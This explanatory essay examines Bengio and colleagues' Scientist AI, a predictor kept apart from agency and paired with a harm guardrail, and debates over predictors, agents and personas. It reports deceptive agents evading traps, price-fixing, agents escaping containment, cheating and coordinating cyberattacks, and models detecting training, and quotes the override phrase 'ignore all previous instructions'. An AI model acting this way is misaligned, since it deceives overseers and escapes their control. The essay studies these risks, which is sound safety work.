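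The result is very sensitive to the number of harmful dimensions. With 50 instead of 10, the same formula gives about 3 × 10^−5, or one in 30,000. With 100, the average arrow reaches the threshold, so the bound no longer offers protection.

The paper also contains a far smaller number, 10^−20000, which is only a rough heuristic. In its example, a chatbot could do severe psychological harm to 100 users if the guardrail misjudged 100 critical messages to each. If 1 per cent of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000 = 10^−20000. Bengio and colleagues say that the 1 per cent is illustrative and that their theorem does not assume independence.

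Independence is also the least plausible assumption for a neural network, which uses the same parameters for every answer. A network that fails to detect emotional dependence in one conversation will probably miss it in others. If a single flaw caused all 10,000 errors, and 1 per cent of predictors had that flaw, then 1 per cent of predictors would make all 10,000 errors. An inner optimiser would be a flaw of this kind, since one goal could coordinate any number of answers.

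### Testing the argument

The theorem follows from its premise by algebra alone. The premise requires C_bad to be finite, but the bound is useful only if C_bad is small compared with 1/R_shell. In the geometric case, a C_bad of about 2 × 10^31 would raise the bound to 1, which does not constrain a probability.

Training regularly finds things that are even rarer than that factor implies. A predictor that guesses at random has about a 1 in 10^301 chance of answering 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly, yet training produces networks that answer many more than that correctly. Rarity alone is therefore no protection against accidental goals.

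Bengio and colleagues sort predictors by loss to answer this objection. Training finds accurate predictors because it reduces the loss step by step. Within a band, the loss is nearly constant, so it does not guide training towards the dangerous predictors. Consequence-invariant training, which treats futures alike when the evidence and the prior do not distinguish them, also removes any direct reward for harmful effects. Training would concentrate on dangerous predictors only if it were guided by something that happened to correlate with danger.

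This answers the simple version of the objection, but a property that training favours may well be correlated with danger. Gradient descent tends to favour simple networks among those with equal loss. If a planner is a compact way to produce good predictions, as Hubinger and colleagues suggest, this preference would favour networks that contain planners. C_bad could then be large even though nobody had rewarded a consequence. The sparsity argument therefore depends on how the debate about inner optimisers is resolved.

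An appendix to the paper breaks the problem into parts. It bounds the share of dangerous predictors in a band by

exp[K + K_μ + ln(N_H) − S].

S measures how rare dangerous predictors are under an even spread over the band, and is 72.2 in the geometric case. K measures how strongly features that affect training, such as the size of the gradients, happen to indicate danger. K_μ measures how far the random starting networks depart from an even spread, and N_H is the number of error patterns that would lead to harm. The bound would be about 5 × 10^−19 if K, K_μ and ln(N_H) were each 10, but it would be worthless if they added up to 72.2.

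Bengio and colleagues expect K and ln(N_H) to grow with the number of harmful dimensions, not with the far larger total. They also think a sensible starting point could make K_μ favourable, because a network that initially gives every event a probability near 0.5 is unlikely to give a harmful event a very low one. But the guardrail compares the risk of releasing an answer with the risk of withholding it. A network that puts both near 0.5 predicts almost no difference between them, so the guardrail would release even a harmful answer. Bengio and colleagues do not prove any of these expectations, and they acknowledge that no one has yet shown that dangerous predictors are rare in a specific scenario.

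Harmful errors may also lie in directions that hardly affect the loss. On the sphere, an error of a given size raises the loss equally in every direction. Suppose instead that squared errors in the 10 harmful dimensions raise the loss only a hundredth as much as those in other dimensions. Predictors with the same loss could then have much larger errors in the harmful dimensions, which would contain about half of their squared error on average. That is five times the threshold, so a typical predictor in the band would be dangerous.

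The paper states this weakness and offers a partial remedy. Training must give a minimum weight to questions about harm, including those used by the guardrail, so that errors on them raise the loss. But a very large number of questions would share that weight, so a few thousand crucial errors might still raise the loss only slightly.

A simpler result in another appendix does not depend on the premise about C_bad. As computation increases, the predictor approaches the posterior, so if deploying the posterior behind the guardrail is safe, deploying the predictor becomes safe in the limit. Training always stops before that limit, so this result does not establish that a predictor trained in practice is safe.

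Bengio and colleagues also propose a test that could refute their claim that R_shell is small. Researchers would train many predictors from different random starting points, sort them into narrow loss bands, and search for dangerous ones, especially in the bands where training tends to end up. Finding many in one band would refute the claim, but a search that found none would prove little. If 10,000 randomly sampled predictors included no dangerous one, the true share could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, so no feasible sample could confirm a figure like 4 × 10^−32.

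Sampling is especially difficult at low loss, where it matters most. R_shell refers to networks with random parameters, and almost none of those have a loss as low as a trained network's, so researchers cannot collect low-loss examples by drawing at random. The paper suggests borrowing methods that physicists use to estimate how many states of a system have a given energy.

Testing K is more practical. Researchers could deliberately build dangerous predictors, match them with harmless ones of equal loss, and check whether the gradients or other features that affect training differ between the two groups. If they do, training could move towards the dangerous predictors even though no one rewards the harm.

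## Predicting agents without being one

A predictor might also pick up a goal from its training text. People write to sell, persuade, comfort and deceive, so a language model trained on human text must predict authors who want things. Bengio and colleagues suspect that learning to imitate such text also teaches a model to imitate human drives, such as self-preservation. They still think a system can predict agents accurately without becoming one.

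### Representing a goal and having one

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) includes a short story completed by a base model, which is a model that has had only pretraining. In the story, Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a senior job. She does not know that David wants the job himself, and he writes her a lukewarm reference.

To complete such a story well, a model needs information about what David wants, and in that sense it represents his goal. It would have the goal only if it chose its words for their effect on David's chances. If the story said that David was about to retire, the model would give a warm reference a higher probability because the evidence about David would be different. It would not need any preference about who gets the job.

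The difference between predicting an agent and being one becomes less clear when someone acts on the predicted text. Suppose a program sends every email that a language model writes, and the model's input is the correspondence of a bank clerk who steals from customers. An auditor writes to ask about a missing deposit. The most accurate prediction of the clerk's reply is a convincing lie, and the program sends it. This email misleads the auditor just as well as one from the clerk would.

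The model and the program together also behave like an agent when circumstances change. If the auditor asks for a bank statement, a clever clerk would forge one, so an accurate forecast contains a forgery. But the lies depend on the evidence about who is writing. If the input now includes a note that the clerk has left and an honest colleague is answering his mail, the predictor's next email should be honest. An agent that wanted the money would read the same note and keep lying, perhaps in the colleague's name.

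Base models can produce some of this behaviour. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) tested two of them on real programming tasks, with tools to carry them out. One often edited the code and tested its changes, but was weak at recovering from errors and finishing the task. The other more often kept exploring the files without making useful edits. Versions with further training did the same kinds of things more reliably.

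### Hubinger's factors

Evan Hubinger, lead author of the 2019 paper on inner optimisers, later proposed ways to tell an agent from a predictor that imitates one. He compares two models that behave identically in training. Model A is a deceptive agent with a long-term goal, and Model B is a predictor whose input leads it to predict what a deceptive agent would do.

One difference is how they react to information about agents in general. Suppose we give both models convincing proof that most deceptive AI systems trained this way end up wanting some outcome X. Model A already has a goal, and facts about other systems give it little reason to change that goal. Model B should start to predict an agent that wants X.

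We cannot directly observe which goal a deceptive model has, so Hubinger suggests a version of the test that uses helpful behaviour. We tell a model what most helpful assistants do and see how much its answers change. A predictor's answers should change more than those of an agent that is trying to help. The agent's answers will also change somewhat, because what other helpful assistants do is evidence about what helps. The test therefore ranks models as more or less like predictors, but does not show whether any one of them is a predictor. It also fails if the model does not believe what it is told.

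The other difference is that a predictor averages over many possible agents, while an agent is one of them. Suppose a trap gives a deceptive system a chance to misbehave, apparently unobserved, and 99 per cent of deceptive systems would recognise the trap. Model A, the agent, then has a 99 per cent chance of being a system that never misbehaves in the trap, however many times we run it. Model B, the predictor, should give misbehaviour a probability of about 1 per cent each time. In 500 fresh attempts, the chance of seeing Model B misbehave at least once is 1 − 0.99^500, or more than 99 per cent.

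The simplest test for telling a predictor from an agent, which Hubinger credits to the researchers Jacob Pfau and Ethan Perez, is to fill the prompt with examples of the model behaving badly and then ask it something new. A predictor should infer that it is probably predicting a bad agent and continue the pattern, while an agent with stable aims should behave well regardless of the examples.

Bayes' rule shows why a predictor would continue a run of harmful answers. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1 per cent of the assistants in the training text are bad, and that bad assistants give harmful answers 50 per cent of the time and good ones 5 per cent of the time. Each harmful answer in the prompt then multiplies the odds of a bad assistant by ten. Three of them raise the odds from 1:99 to 1,000:99, or a probability of 91 per cent. The predicted chance that the next answer is harmful rises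 from about 5 per cent to 46 per cent.

The same arithmetic limits what we can conclude from the test. If the model's prior for a bad assistant were one in a million, three bad examples would raise it to only one in a thousand, and the model would still answer well. Good behaviour could therefore come from an agent with stable aims or from a predictor with a very low prior for a bad assistant.

### Bad examples in the prompt

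Several recent experiments resemble this test, though most used models that had received further training. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, asked models to keep a running total by looking up one number per turn and adding it. The researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of mistakes. They counted a turn as correct if the model added properly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an earlier mistake did not by itself make a later answer wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 still fell as the share of planted mistakes rose, and larger models were more susceptible. Models that reason at length before they answer did not show the effect.

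*Pigeonholing* (2026) reports a similar pattern in seven open-weight models on hard multiple-choice questions. More than 75 per cent of their wrong answers repeated a mistake already in the prompt. *Contextual Drag* (2026) finds that failed attempts in the prompt bias even reasoning models towards similar errors, though the effect is weaker in frontier models than in small ones. Labelling an attempt as wrong did not remove the effect.

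These results are consistent with a model that continues whatever kind of text it is given. But they concern mistakes, and a page of bad arithmetic could also confuse an agent with stable aims, so tests of aims are more informative.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, told models to maximise profit in a simulated stock market while messages in the simulation urged them to favour companies with low emissions. Every model except the older GPT-4o-mini kept to the goal for 30 steps. The researchers then had the other models take over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted from the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued the drift. Reasoning models resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the experiments.

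Some of this drift has a more ordinary explanation. In some runs the models stated the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but did not sell the shares they had inherited. In another experiment, models pursued profit for 15 steps before the instructions changed to ask for low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch. This result is hard to interpret. A predictor might keep pursuing profit because it continues the pattern, and an agent might do so because it has adopted the old goal.

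In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether bad advice on one subject in a prompt makes a model give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. They kept the advice the same and changed only how the prompt presented it. A Gemini model's rate of misaligned answers to these questions was about 30 percentage points higher when the advice appeared as examples of the assistant's own answers than when the advice appeared as quotations from documents. With quotations, the rate stayed below 1 per cent.

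A predictor should make this distinction, because an assistant's earlier answers, unlike a stranger's words, are evidence about its next one. But an obedient agent might make it too, because the examples also serve as an implicit instruction to carry on in the same way. In a further experiment, the researchers put the bad advice into a real conversation history as the assistant's own earlier replies. The rate stayed below 5 per cent unless the prompt also included an instruction to continue in the same style. This supports obedience, rather than inference from the earlier replies, as the explanation. Liu and colleagues note that ordinary instruction-following could explain their results.

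They found no such spread in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5. Under Pfau and Perez's test, this makes those models look more like agents with stable aims, although a strong prior that the assistant is good would produce the same result.

### What further training changes

*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024), an early study of how base models differ from assistants, tested whether assistants are still good predictors. The researchers compared Llama 2 and OLMo base models with assistants that developers had made by training those models further on human preferences. The assistants were worse at predicting the next word in every kind of text used, including chat data similar to what they had learned from. They still did worse after the researchers trained both sets of models on those kinds of text.

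The assistants were much better than base models at predicting their own text. On its own text, an assistant gave its most likely next word an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for a base model. Li and colleagues also collected 100 answers to the same question and found that many contained the same long phrases in the same order. They call these phrases anchor spans and compare them to an outline that the model fills in.

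The researchers suggest that the loss of predictive skill may be unavoidable. To write a long answer or carry out a plan, an agent must be able to rely on its own later choices, so it benefits from making its future predictable. A predictor of other people's text must instead preserve all the real uncertainty about what comes next. This is a plausible reason for a trade-off, but the experiment does not show that one is necessary. Preference training also rewards a narrow range of answers, which would by itself make a model worse at predicting everything else people write. The researchers also point out that one system could contain separate models for predicting and acting.

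Later work supports the claim about self-prediction. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) finds that models with further training can implicitly recognise when their input is their own earlier output, and become more certain of what comes next. Their uncertainty rises if an experimenter begins the answer on a topic the model was unlikely to choose. A base model remains a "passive observer" of the text. Other researchers have tried to teach acting models to predict again. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) examines training agents to forecast what they will observe after an action.

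A coin-flip experiment by Marks and colleagues bears more directly on whether a model has goals. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user offers two tasks and flips a coin to decide between them. One task was a simple dice problem, which the model tends to prefer, and the other was a harmful request. The message broke off just before the result, and the model had to continue the user's words. It wrote "heads", which led to the dice problem, 88 per cent of the time, and "tails" 1 per cent of the time. Across 50 versions, with different tasks and with heads and tails swapped, it favoured the outcome that led to the preferred task. The base model typically gave each side about 50 per cent.

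This is very close to the working test for an agentic predictor, because only the consequences of the flip changed and the forecast moved towards the preferred outcome. But a model could also shift its forecast because it had learned to expect conversations to go the way the assistant would like. That would be a false belief about coins rather than an attempt to control the flip. Either way, the base model gave the better forecast, and further training introduced the bias.

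### Where the agency sits

Today's assistants pursue goals in some sense. For example, they search through files to complete a task. Marks and colleagues also mention a simulated business in which Claude Opus 4.6 fixed prices with competitors to raise its profits. Researchers disagree about which part of the system produces this behaviour.

The debate goes back to *Simulators*, an essay published online in 2022 under the name janus. It described a language model as a simulator that can produce many characters without being any of them. On this view, the model only predicts text, even if the characters have goals. In 2023, *Conditioning Predictive Models* examined how to apply this idea in practice, by choosing a predictive model's input so that the text it predicts is useful and safe.

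*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes a newer view that gives one character, the helpful assistant, a much larger role. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic call their version the persona selection model. On their account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and further training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If this account is complete, all the agency would belong to the Assistant, which would be like a person living in a simulation, with the model as the operating system that runs it.

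Some odd behaviour fits this view well. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips. Making paperclips is a stock example in writing about dangerous AI, and it is hard to see how training could have rewarded that goal. The model seems to have continued the reasoning as an AI character in its training text would. Similarly, training a model to write insecure code can make it express a wish to harm people. This does not happen when the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, since the code is then no longer evidence that the Assistant is malicious.

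On the opposite view, the agency lies in the underlying model. Supporters picture the model as a shoggoth, a monster from horror fiction, that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off. Without the usual chat format, however, Claude Opus 4.6 treated a bare request for a poem about cats as part of a data file and continued the file. This counts against a strong version of the view, because a model with firm aims of its own would probably show them outside conversations too, and mostly this does not happen. The coin flips are an exception, which Marks and colleagues think could reflect preferences in the underlying model or traits of the Assistant carrying over into other text.

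A simple mechanism that chooses between characters could also be agentic. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to deny knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to make Alice lie, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case the system deceives its users even though neither character lies, so checking the characters' honesty would not reveal the deception.

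*ANIMASK* (2026) offers some evidence that the character a model plays does not fully determine its decisions. It had six models play characters from 40 existing stories and compared 3,846 decisions with what the same model did without the role. In about three quarters of cases, the character would already have accepted the model's default choice. In the rest, the model was more cautious than the character, and the stories overall became flatter and cooler than the originals. This shows that a model's habits shape the characters it plays, but a habit of caution need not serve any goal.

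The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that there is any lasting subject in a language model. He argues that almost nothing except the written transcript connects the model's computation of one word to its computation of the next, and he calls the apparent partner in a conversation a "persisting interlocutor illusion". Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model also carries forward a great deal of internal information from earlier words. In one mid-sized model, predicting the 101st word draws on 64,000 separate channels of such information. They think the best candidates for a mind are the model as it runs in one conversation, or a character that it sustains. This debate is about minds, but a system can steer events towards a goal whether or not it has a mind.

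*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) takes a position between the simulator picture and the idea of a model with a self. It accepts that models simulate many characters but finds that the Assistant has a special place among them. Some models that have had further training can recognise their own writing from a sentence or two. According to the paper, they are recognising the Assistant's writing, so any "self" they have is that character.

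The character view fits the evidence best for most everyday behaviour, but not as a complete account. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete it is, and expect that much more training after the prediction stage would give other kinds of agency more chance to develop. Such training includes reinforcement learning, which can make a model attend to its grader. An assistant is not a disinterested predictor on any of these views, because even on the character view its words are those of someone who wants something.

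### Separating claims from facts

Bengio and colleagues want to remove the character from the answers. They would rewrite the training data so that "someone wrote X" and "X is true" are different statements, and then ask the predictor only about the second kind. They would also train the predictor from scratch instead of starting from an existing language model.

A program would turn every source into one of two kinds of record, a communication act or a fact. Most text would become a communication act, which records that a named source made a statement at a certain time and place. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements would become facts. If a website says the Earth is flat, the record is still true because the website did say so. Even "Hello!", which is neither true nor false, becomes a true statement about who said it.

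The truth of most claims is therefore never in the data, so the predictor has to infer it. During training, a component called the Explainer proposes unobserved statements that might account for each record. When the record is "the author wrote X", the Explainer must include "X is true", along with other statements such as "the author wanted to sell something". The predictor gives these statements probabilities, and training adjusts the probabilities according to how well the statements explain the data.

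An example with invented figures shows what the separation achieves. Suppose 90 per cent of banks are sound. If a newspaper asks, the manager of a sound bank says "our bank is sound" with probability 0.9. The manager of an unsound bank, hoping to prevent a run, says it with probability 0.8. The data contain a record that one manager said this and a measurement from the bank's accounts showing a sudden dependence on expensive funding. Such dependence appears at 5 per cent of sound banks and half of unsound ones.

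The weight for a sound bank is the prior times the probability of each piece of evidence:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.0405.

For an unsound bank it is

0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.0400.

The probability that the bank is sound is therefore 0.0405/0.0805, or about 50 per cent. The manager's statement barely affected this figure, because managers say much the same thing whether or not their bank is sound.

If the manager's answers depend only on whether the bank is sound, the probability that the manager will tell the next reporter "our bank is sound" is 0.50 × 0.9 + 0.50 × 0.8, or about 85 per cent. A model that imitates the manager would therefore usually reassure a worried depositor, whereas a predictor asked whether the bank is sound would report even odds. The predictor uses the manager's wish to prevent a run to explain the manager's words, but it does not slant its own answer to prevent one.

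The same applies to the thieving clerk. Someone could ask the predictor whether the deposit is missing because the clerk took it, and it would return a probability, but it would not write the clerk's next email.

The predictor would still contain everything it needs to imitate people. Bengio and colleagues say that, in principle, users could recover ordinary next-word prediction by asking how likely each next word is. A program that did this with the clerk's correspondence and sent the results would again produce the schemer's text. Safety therefore depends on what people ask the predictor as well as on how they train it.

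### Would it still answer as a person would?

One objection is that changing the wording may not change the meaning. Outside mathematics and science, nearly all the data are things people said. The predictor would see few confirmed facts about politics, history or human motives, so it might learn to treat "X is true" as "a sensible person would say X". Its answers would then present human errors, and perhaps human attempts to persuade, as facts.

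Bengio and colleagues reply that the Explainer's rule trains the predictor on factual statements in every field, including those without confirmed facts. They also expect the predictor to learn the intended meaning because it explains more of the data with fewer assumptions. If a drug causes headaches, that one fact accounts for patients' complaints, doctors' notes and warnings in a dozen languages. A predictor that treated these only as things people say would have to explain each separately. The factual statement must also agree with its paraphrases and translations, conflict with its denials, and fit any measurements.

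This reply is convincing where people's claims vary and measurements can correct them, but weaker where nearly everyone makes the same mistake. "Educated people believe X" is also a single statement that can explain claims in many languages. If no measurement in the data bears on X, even indirectly, the belief and the fact may explain the records equally well, and training would do little to favour the intended meaning.

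When asked after his 2025 talk which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio named a related danger, that the meaning of these unobserved statements might drift. He said he had arguments against it but could not rule it out, and suggested developing tests for it. The 2026 paper also treats the intended meaning as an assumption that needs testing. It acknowledges that a network might contain knowledge it cannot express in words, so no wording of the question would bring it out.

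The paper proposes asking a predictor about the same claim both as a fact and as something a person said, and checking that the answers differ where they should. It also suggests rephrasing or translating factual questions, asking about their opposites, and testing the predictor in fields where the training data contain almost nothing but claims. The most useful cases would be popular false beliefs whose corrections are left out of the training data, with enough indirect evidence left in to work them out. A predictor that had learned the intended meaning would assign a low probability to such a belief being true and a high probability to people saying it.

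## Building an acting system around a predictor

A predictor that only outputs what the evidence supports can still be the main component of an agent. In the earlier chess example, a few lines of code turned a model that rates moves into a player. The same method works for actions outside games.

### The loop

The scaffold around the predictor can run a simple loop. It lists the available actions and uses the predictor to forecast what would happen if someone took each one. It then scores the predicted results with a formula its programmers wrote and carries out the action with the best score.

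Suppose a bank regulator uses such a program, and a speculator who has bet against the bank's shares uses another with the same predictor. In this invented example, a bank run costs the public $100 million and earns the speculator $50 million, and anyone who lends to the bank loses $4 million on the loan.

| Action | Predicted probability of a run | Regulator's expected cost (millions) | Speculator's expected profit (millions) |
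|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.20 | 20 | 10 |
| Publish the bank's accounts | 0.15 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Lend to the bank | 0.05 | 9 | −1.5 |
| Spread a false rumour | 0.80 | 80 | 40 |

The regulator's program lends to the bank, and the speculator's program spreads the rumour. Both programs are agents by the working test, because each would choose differently if its actions had different effects. If rumours started to calm depositors, the speculator's program would stop spreading them. The predictor inside both programs is not an agent, and it gives each of them the same four probabilities.

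The goal is in the scoring formula, so an auditor can read it and the owner can change it without retraining anything. In a language model trained by reward, any goal would be spread across billions of parameters. But an auditor can't tell from the goal alone everything the program will do to reach it. If the regulator's list included freezing every account in the country, and the formula counted only the cost of runs and loans, the program would freeze the accounts.

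The system also needs a list of possible actions. A person can type in four options, but a long plan needs a program to generate them. If developers trained that program by rewarding successful plans, it could be an agent with goals that nobody can inspect. Fornasiere and colleagues therefore have the neutral predictor check whatever a separate generator proposes.

The loop also makes the predictor's mistakes matter more. Suppose 1,000 plans each carry a 10 per cent chance of serious harm. The predictor estimates this chance correctly for 990 of them but puts it at 1 per cent for the other ten. A random choice would land on one of those ten one time in a hundred, while code that picks the plan with the lowest predicted chance of harm would choose one of them every time.

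### Answers that are plans

A user may not need a loop. Suppose a candidate asks a predictor which of a million possible campaign messages would be most likely to win the vote. The correct answer is the most effective message, even if it is a lie. Picking it out of a million is about 20 bits of selection on the scale used earlier.

Suppose a candidate asks an honest predictor which message would most help them win an election. The predictor does not choose its answer for its effect on the election, and it would give the same answer to a historian who never planned to use it. But if the candidate prints the message, they get much the same result as if they had hired an agent to win, because they supplied the goal and, by asking for the most effective message, made the question an optimisation problem.

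The predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose takes a statement and returns a probability, so it cannot directly answer a question such as "Which message would work best?" The caller has to submit a separate statement about each candidate message. The search then happens in the caller's code, where other people can limit or record it, but a program that tests a million messages would still find the best one.

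### Tools and agents

The debate about such systems goes back to 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, the research organisation where Eliezer Yudkowsky worked. One of his objections was that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. A forum post reprinted this objection as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*.

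Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as programs that share a first step, calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The tool then explains the result to the user, whereas the agent carries out the action. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can ignore it or change the settings. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect the tool to deceive anyone, since neither of its steps is an instruction to maximise anything in the world.

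Karnofsky thought that AI with general abilities would probably work this way too, because nearly all existing software did. He also answered two objections. If a tool needed more data, it could output a request for it, and people could collect it. If some developers built agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals, they would already be ignoring ordinary caution and would be unlikely to slow down for a theory of safe goals, so the remedy would be security measures to stop them.

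Yudkowsky answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). Karnofsky had written out his tool as a loop much like the regulator's, except that the last line reported the best action. Yudkowsky objected that no real program can try every possible action. A real program needs a method for generating promising ones, and its answer will depend partly on which actions that method can easily generate. To plan better than people on hard problems, the program might have to do original research and write software, which would make it much less transparent than a list of scored routes.

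Yudkowsky also worried about the reporting step. The chess computer Deep Blue could justify a move only with a search tree of billions of sequences. If users ask for plans they can understand, the programmers may start to score each explanation by how it changes the user's beliefs. In an example he borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program tells the patient that death is certain and near, and the patient commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

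The danger in this example is real, but it arises only if a program scores its own reports by their effects. The regulator's loop scores loans and rumours, and if its last line just prints the table, it doesn't compare different wordings of the printout. A commenter on the reprint of Karnofsky's objection pointed out that the important choice is whether the program predicts what happens if people carry out an action or what happens if the program outputs it. A program that uses the second prediction to pick its output is choosing words for their effect, even if a person has to approve every step.

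Yudkowsky also disputed the claim that most software makes suggestions. A car adjusts its fuel mix without the driver's approval, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People notice the software that interacts with them, but most software acts on its own because human advice is usually not worth the trouble of getting it.

### The pressure towards agents

Gwern Branwen developed that last point in the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. His economic argument is that people want results more than advice. For example, a traveller would rather be driven somewhere than given directions. Human approval also becomes a bottleneck as the machine gets faster. Suppose the model takes one minute to make a decision and a person takes nine to check it. Making the model ten times faster only reduces the total from 10 minutes to 9.1, while removing the check reduces it to one minute.

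People may also stop contributing much. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, the people at first chose most of the moves. Later they picked among the program's suggestions. By about 2007, according to Branwen, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

Branwen's technical argument is that agents will also be better at thinking. A system that can choose which examples to study, how long to calculate and which experiment to run next will learn more from the same resources. For instance, medical researchers can get more precise results by assigning more patients to the treatments whose effects are hardest to estimate than by dividing patients equally. He adds that an agent can always decline to act, so with enough data to learn when acting is useless, it should do at least as well as any tool.

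The economic argument is stronger than the technical one. Many of the technical examples involve choices inside a calculation, such as which part of an image to examine closely, and a system can make such choices well without preferring any state of the outside world. Experiments do affect the world, but explicit code could choose them with a predictor's help. The point that an agent can always decline to act concerns what the agent could achieve, not whether it would be safe.

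By 2026, the economic prediction had largely come true, and the leading AI companies had concentrated on agents. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, published that September, Bengio described months of serious incidents in which agents had escaped containment to cheat on assigned tasks, tried to avoid detection, and worked together towards goals that nobody had set, including cyberattacks.

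Karnofsky was also partly right, because large language models acquired broad abilities from next-word prediction before developers trained them to act. Developers therefore did not have to start with an agent to get general ability. The spread of agents is weak evidence for Branwen's technical argument, because customers' demand for finished work would explain that spread even if tools reasoned as well as agents.

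The incidents of 2026 show that agents built by current methods can do serious harm, but they do not settle which designs are safe. Current methods include training that rewards results, which the predictor's training rules forbid. An agent made of readable code and an honest predictor might fail in other ways, for instance through a badly written formula, but none of the incidents involved such an agent.

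### Scientist AI as a system

Scientist AI is an attempt to get useful work from a predictor while keeping any agency in code that people can inspect. The predictor can answer a question immediately or average over explanations that its Explainer component proposes. The system can then show those explanations to the user. The scaffold applies the guardrail before releasing an answer.

The guardrail compares two of the predictor's own estimates. One is the probability of a named harm H if the system releases the answer q, and the other is the probability of H if it withholds q. Both take account of the context c, which may include earlier questions and answers. Bengio and colleagues measure the difference in log-odds:

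rise = logit Q(H | c, release q) − logit Q(H | c, withhold q), where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)).

If the rise reaches a threshold α, the system returns the word "noprediction" in place of the answer.

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives an example. A user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the probability at 55 per cent, and estimates a 30 per cent chance that releasing this figure would lead to the harm its designers have named. The system withholds it. LawZero gives no figure for the risk if the system stays silent, so suppose that it is 1 per cent and that α is 0.7, which allows the odds of harm to roughly double. Then:

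logit(0.30) = ln(0.30/0.70) ≈ −0.85;

logit(0.01) = ln(0.01/0.99) ≈ −4.60;

rise ≈ −0.85 + 4.60 = 3.75.

The answer would multiply the odds of harm by about 42, so the guardrail blocks it. Answering a question about tomorrow's rain might leave the risk unchanged at 1 per cent, in which case the user gets the forecast.

Using log-odds makes the rule stricter about rare harms than about likely ones. At the same threshold, the guardrail would block an answer that raised the chance of a catastrophe from one in a million to three in a million, because the log-odds would rise by about 1.1. It would release an answer that raised the chance of harm from 50 to 66 per cent, because the log-odds would rise by only about 0.66. Designers who expect harm to be likely anyway would need a lower threshold.

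The rule also depends on silence being the safe choice, as it is with the toxin. But if a regulator asks whether a bank is about to fail, silence could cost depositors their savings. Bengio and colleagues say such cases need a separate analysis. If the guardrail checks an agent's actions, its designers must also specify a cautious action for the agent to fall back on.

With its guardrail, the system's behaviour depends on the consequences of its answers. It might withhold an answer that became more dangerous to release, even if the predictor's estimate of that answer had not changed. By the working test, this is a limited kind of agency. Bengio and colleagues intend it and consider it acceptable because the preference is written into the scaffold and the predictor's training never rewards it.

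### What LawZero has built

LawZero began in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic donors, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a promotional article from November 2026. In July 2026 LawZero announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing power for training and evaluating core components of Scientist AI. That September it announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars.

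The published results are mostly theory. LawZero's *Research* page listed three papers in late November 2026, and none reports results from a trained Scientist AI. The only one with measurements tests existing language models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families. While a model read one sentence of a text, the researchers switched off some of its internal signals or added random noise to them. They then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. The models could easily identify it, often with perfect accuracy, and could learn from examples to distinguish the two kinds of disturbance. Because developers also switch off signals during training, the researchers raise the possibility that a model could notice when it is being trained. The finding is relevant to safety testing, but it is not evidence about how well Scientist AI works.

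Parts of the design are unfinished. The July 2026 paper states what the program that separates claims from facts must do, but does not give a complete algorithm for it. Be Giant reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

The first Scientist AI product will probably be a guardrail for other companies' AI. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* describes the immediate goal as a tool that attaches to existing models, and a new model as a later possibility. When an agent such as Claude or Gemini proposed an action, Scientist AI would estimate the chance of harm and block the action if that chance was too high.

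### Capability and misuse

LawZero says that accuracy and safety reinforce each other in its design, but that claim is about the predictor's answers. A system built around the predictor may still be slower or less effective than an agent trained directly for results, because it must make two estimates of harm to check each answer, and a cautious threshold will block some harmless answers.

Using Scientist AI as a guardrail avoids much of this burden, because the other company's agent takes the actions. It also eases the bottleneck that Branwen described, since a program can check actions far faster than a person can. But the underlying agent keeps whatever goals it acquired in training, and safety depends on the guardrail recognising every dangerous action.

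An honest predictor offers little protection against misuse by its owner. The speculator's program needed only true probabilities and a harmful formula. Since the guardrail is part of the scaffold, anyone who controls the scaffold can raise the threshold or remove the check. Bengio and colleagues' safety argument does not cover deliberate misuse or the safety of agents that other people build on the predictor.

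Outsiders who have to use the system as LawZero supplies it would find it harder to misuse. Attempts to trick language models often include the command "ignore all previous instructions". Scientist AI would treat this as a record that somebody wrote those words. LawZero therefore expects many familiar tricks to become less effective, though it says the matter needs more study. A patient attacker might still split a dangerous question into harmless-looking parts.

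### Who defines harm

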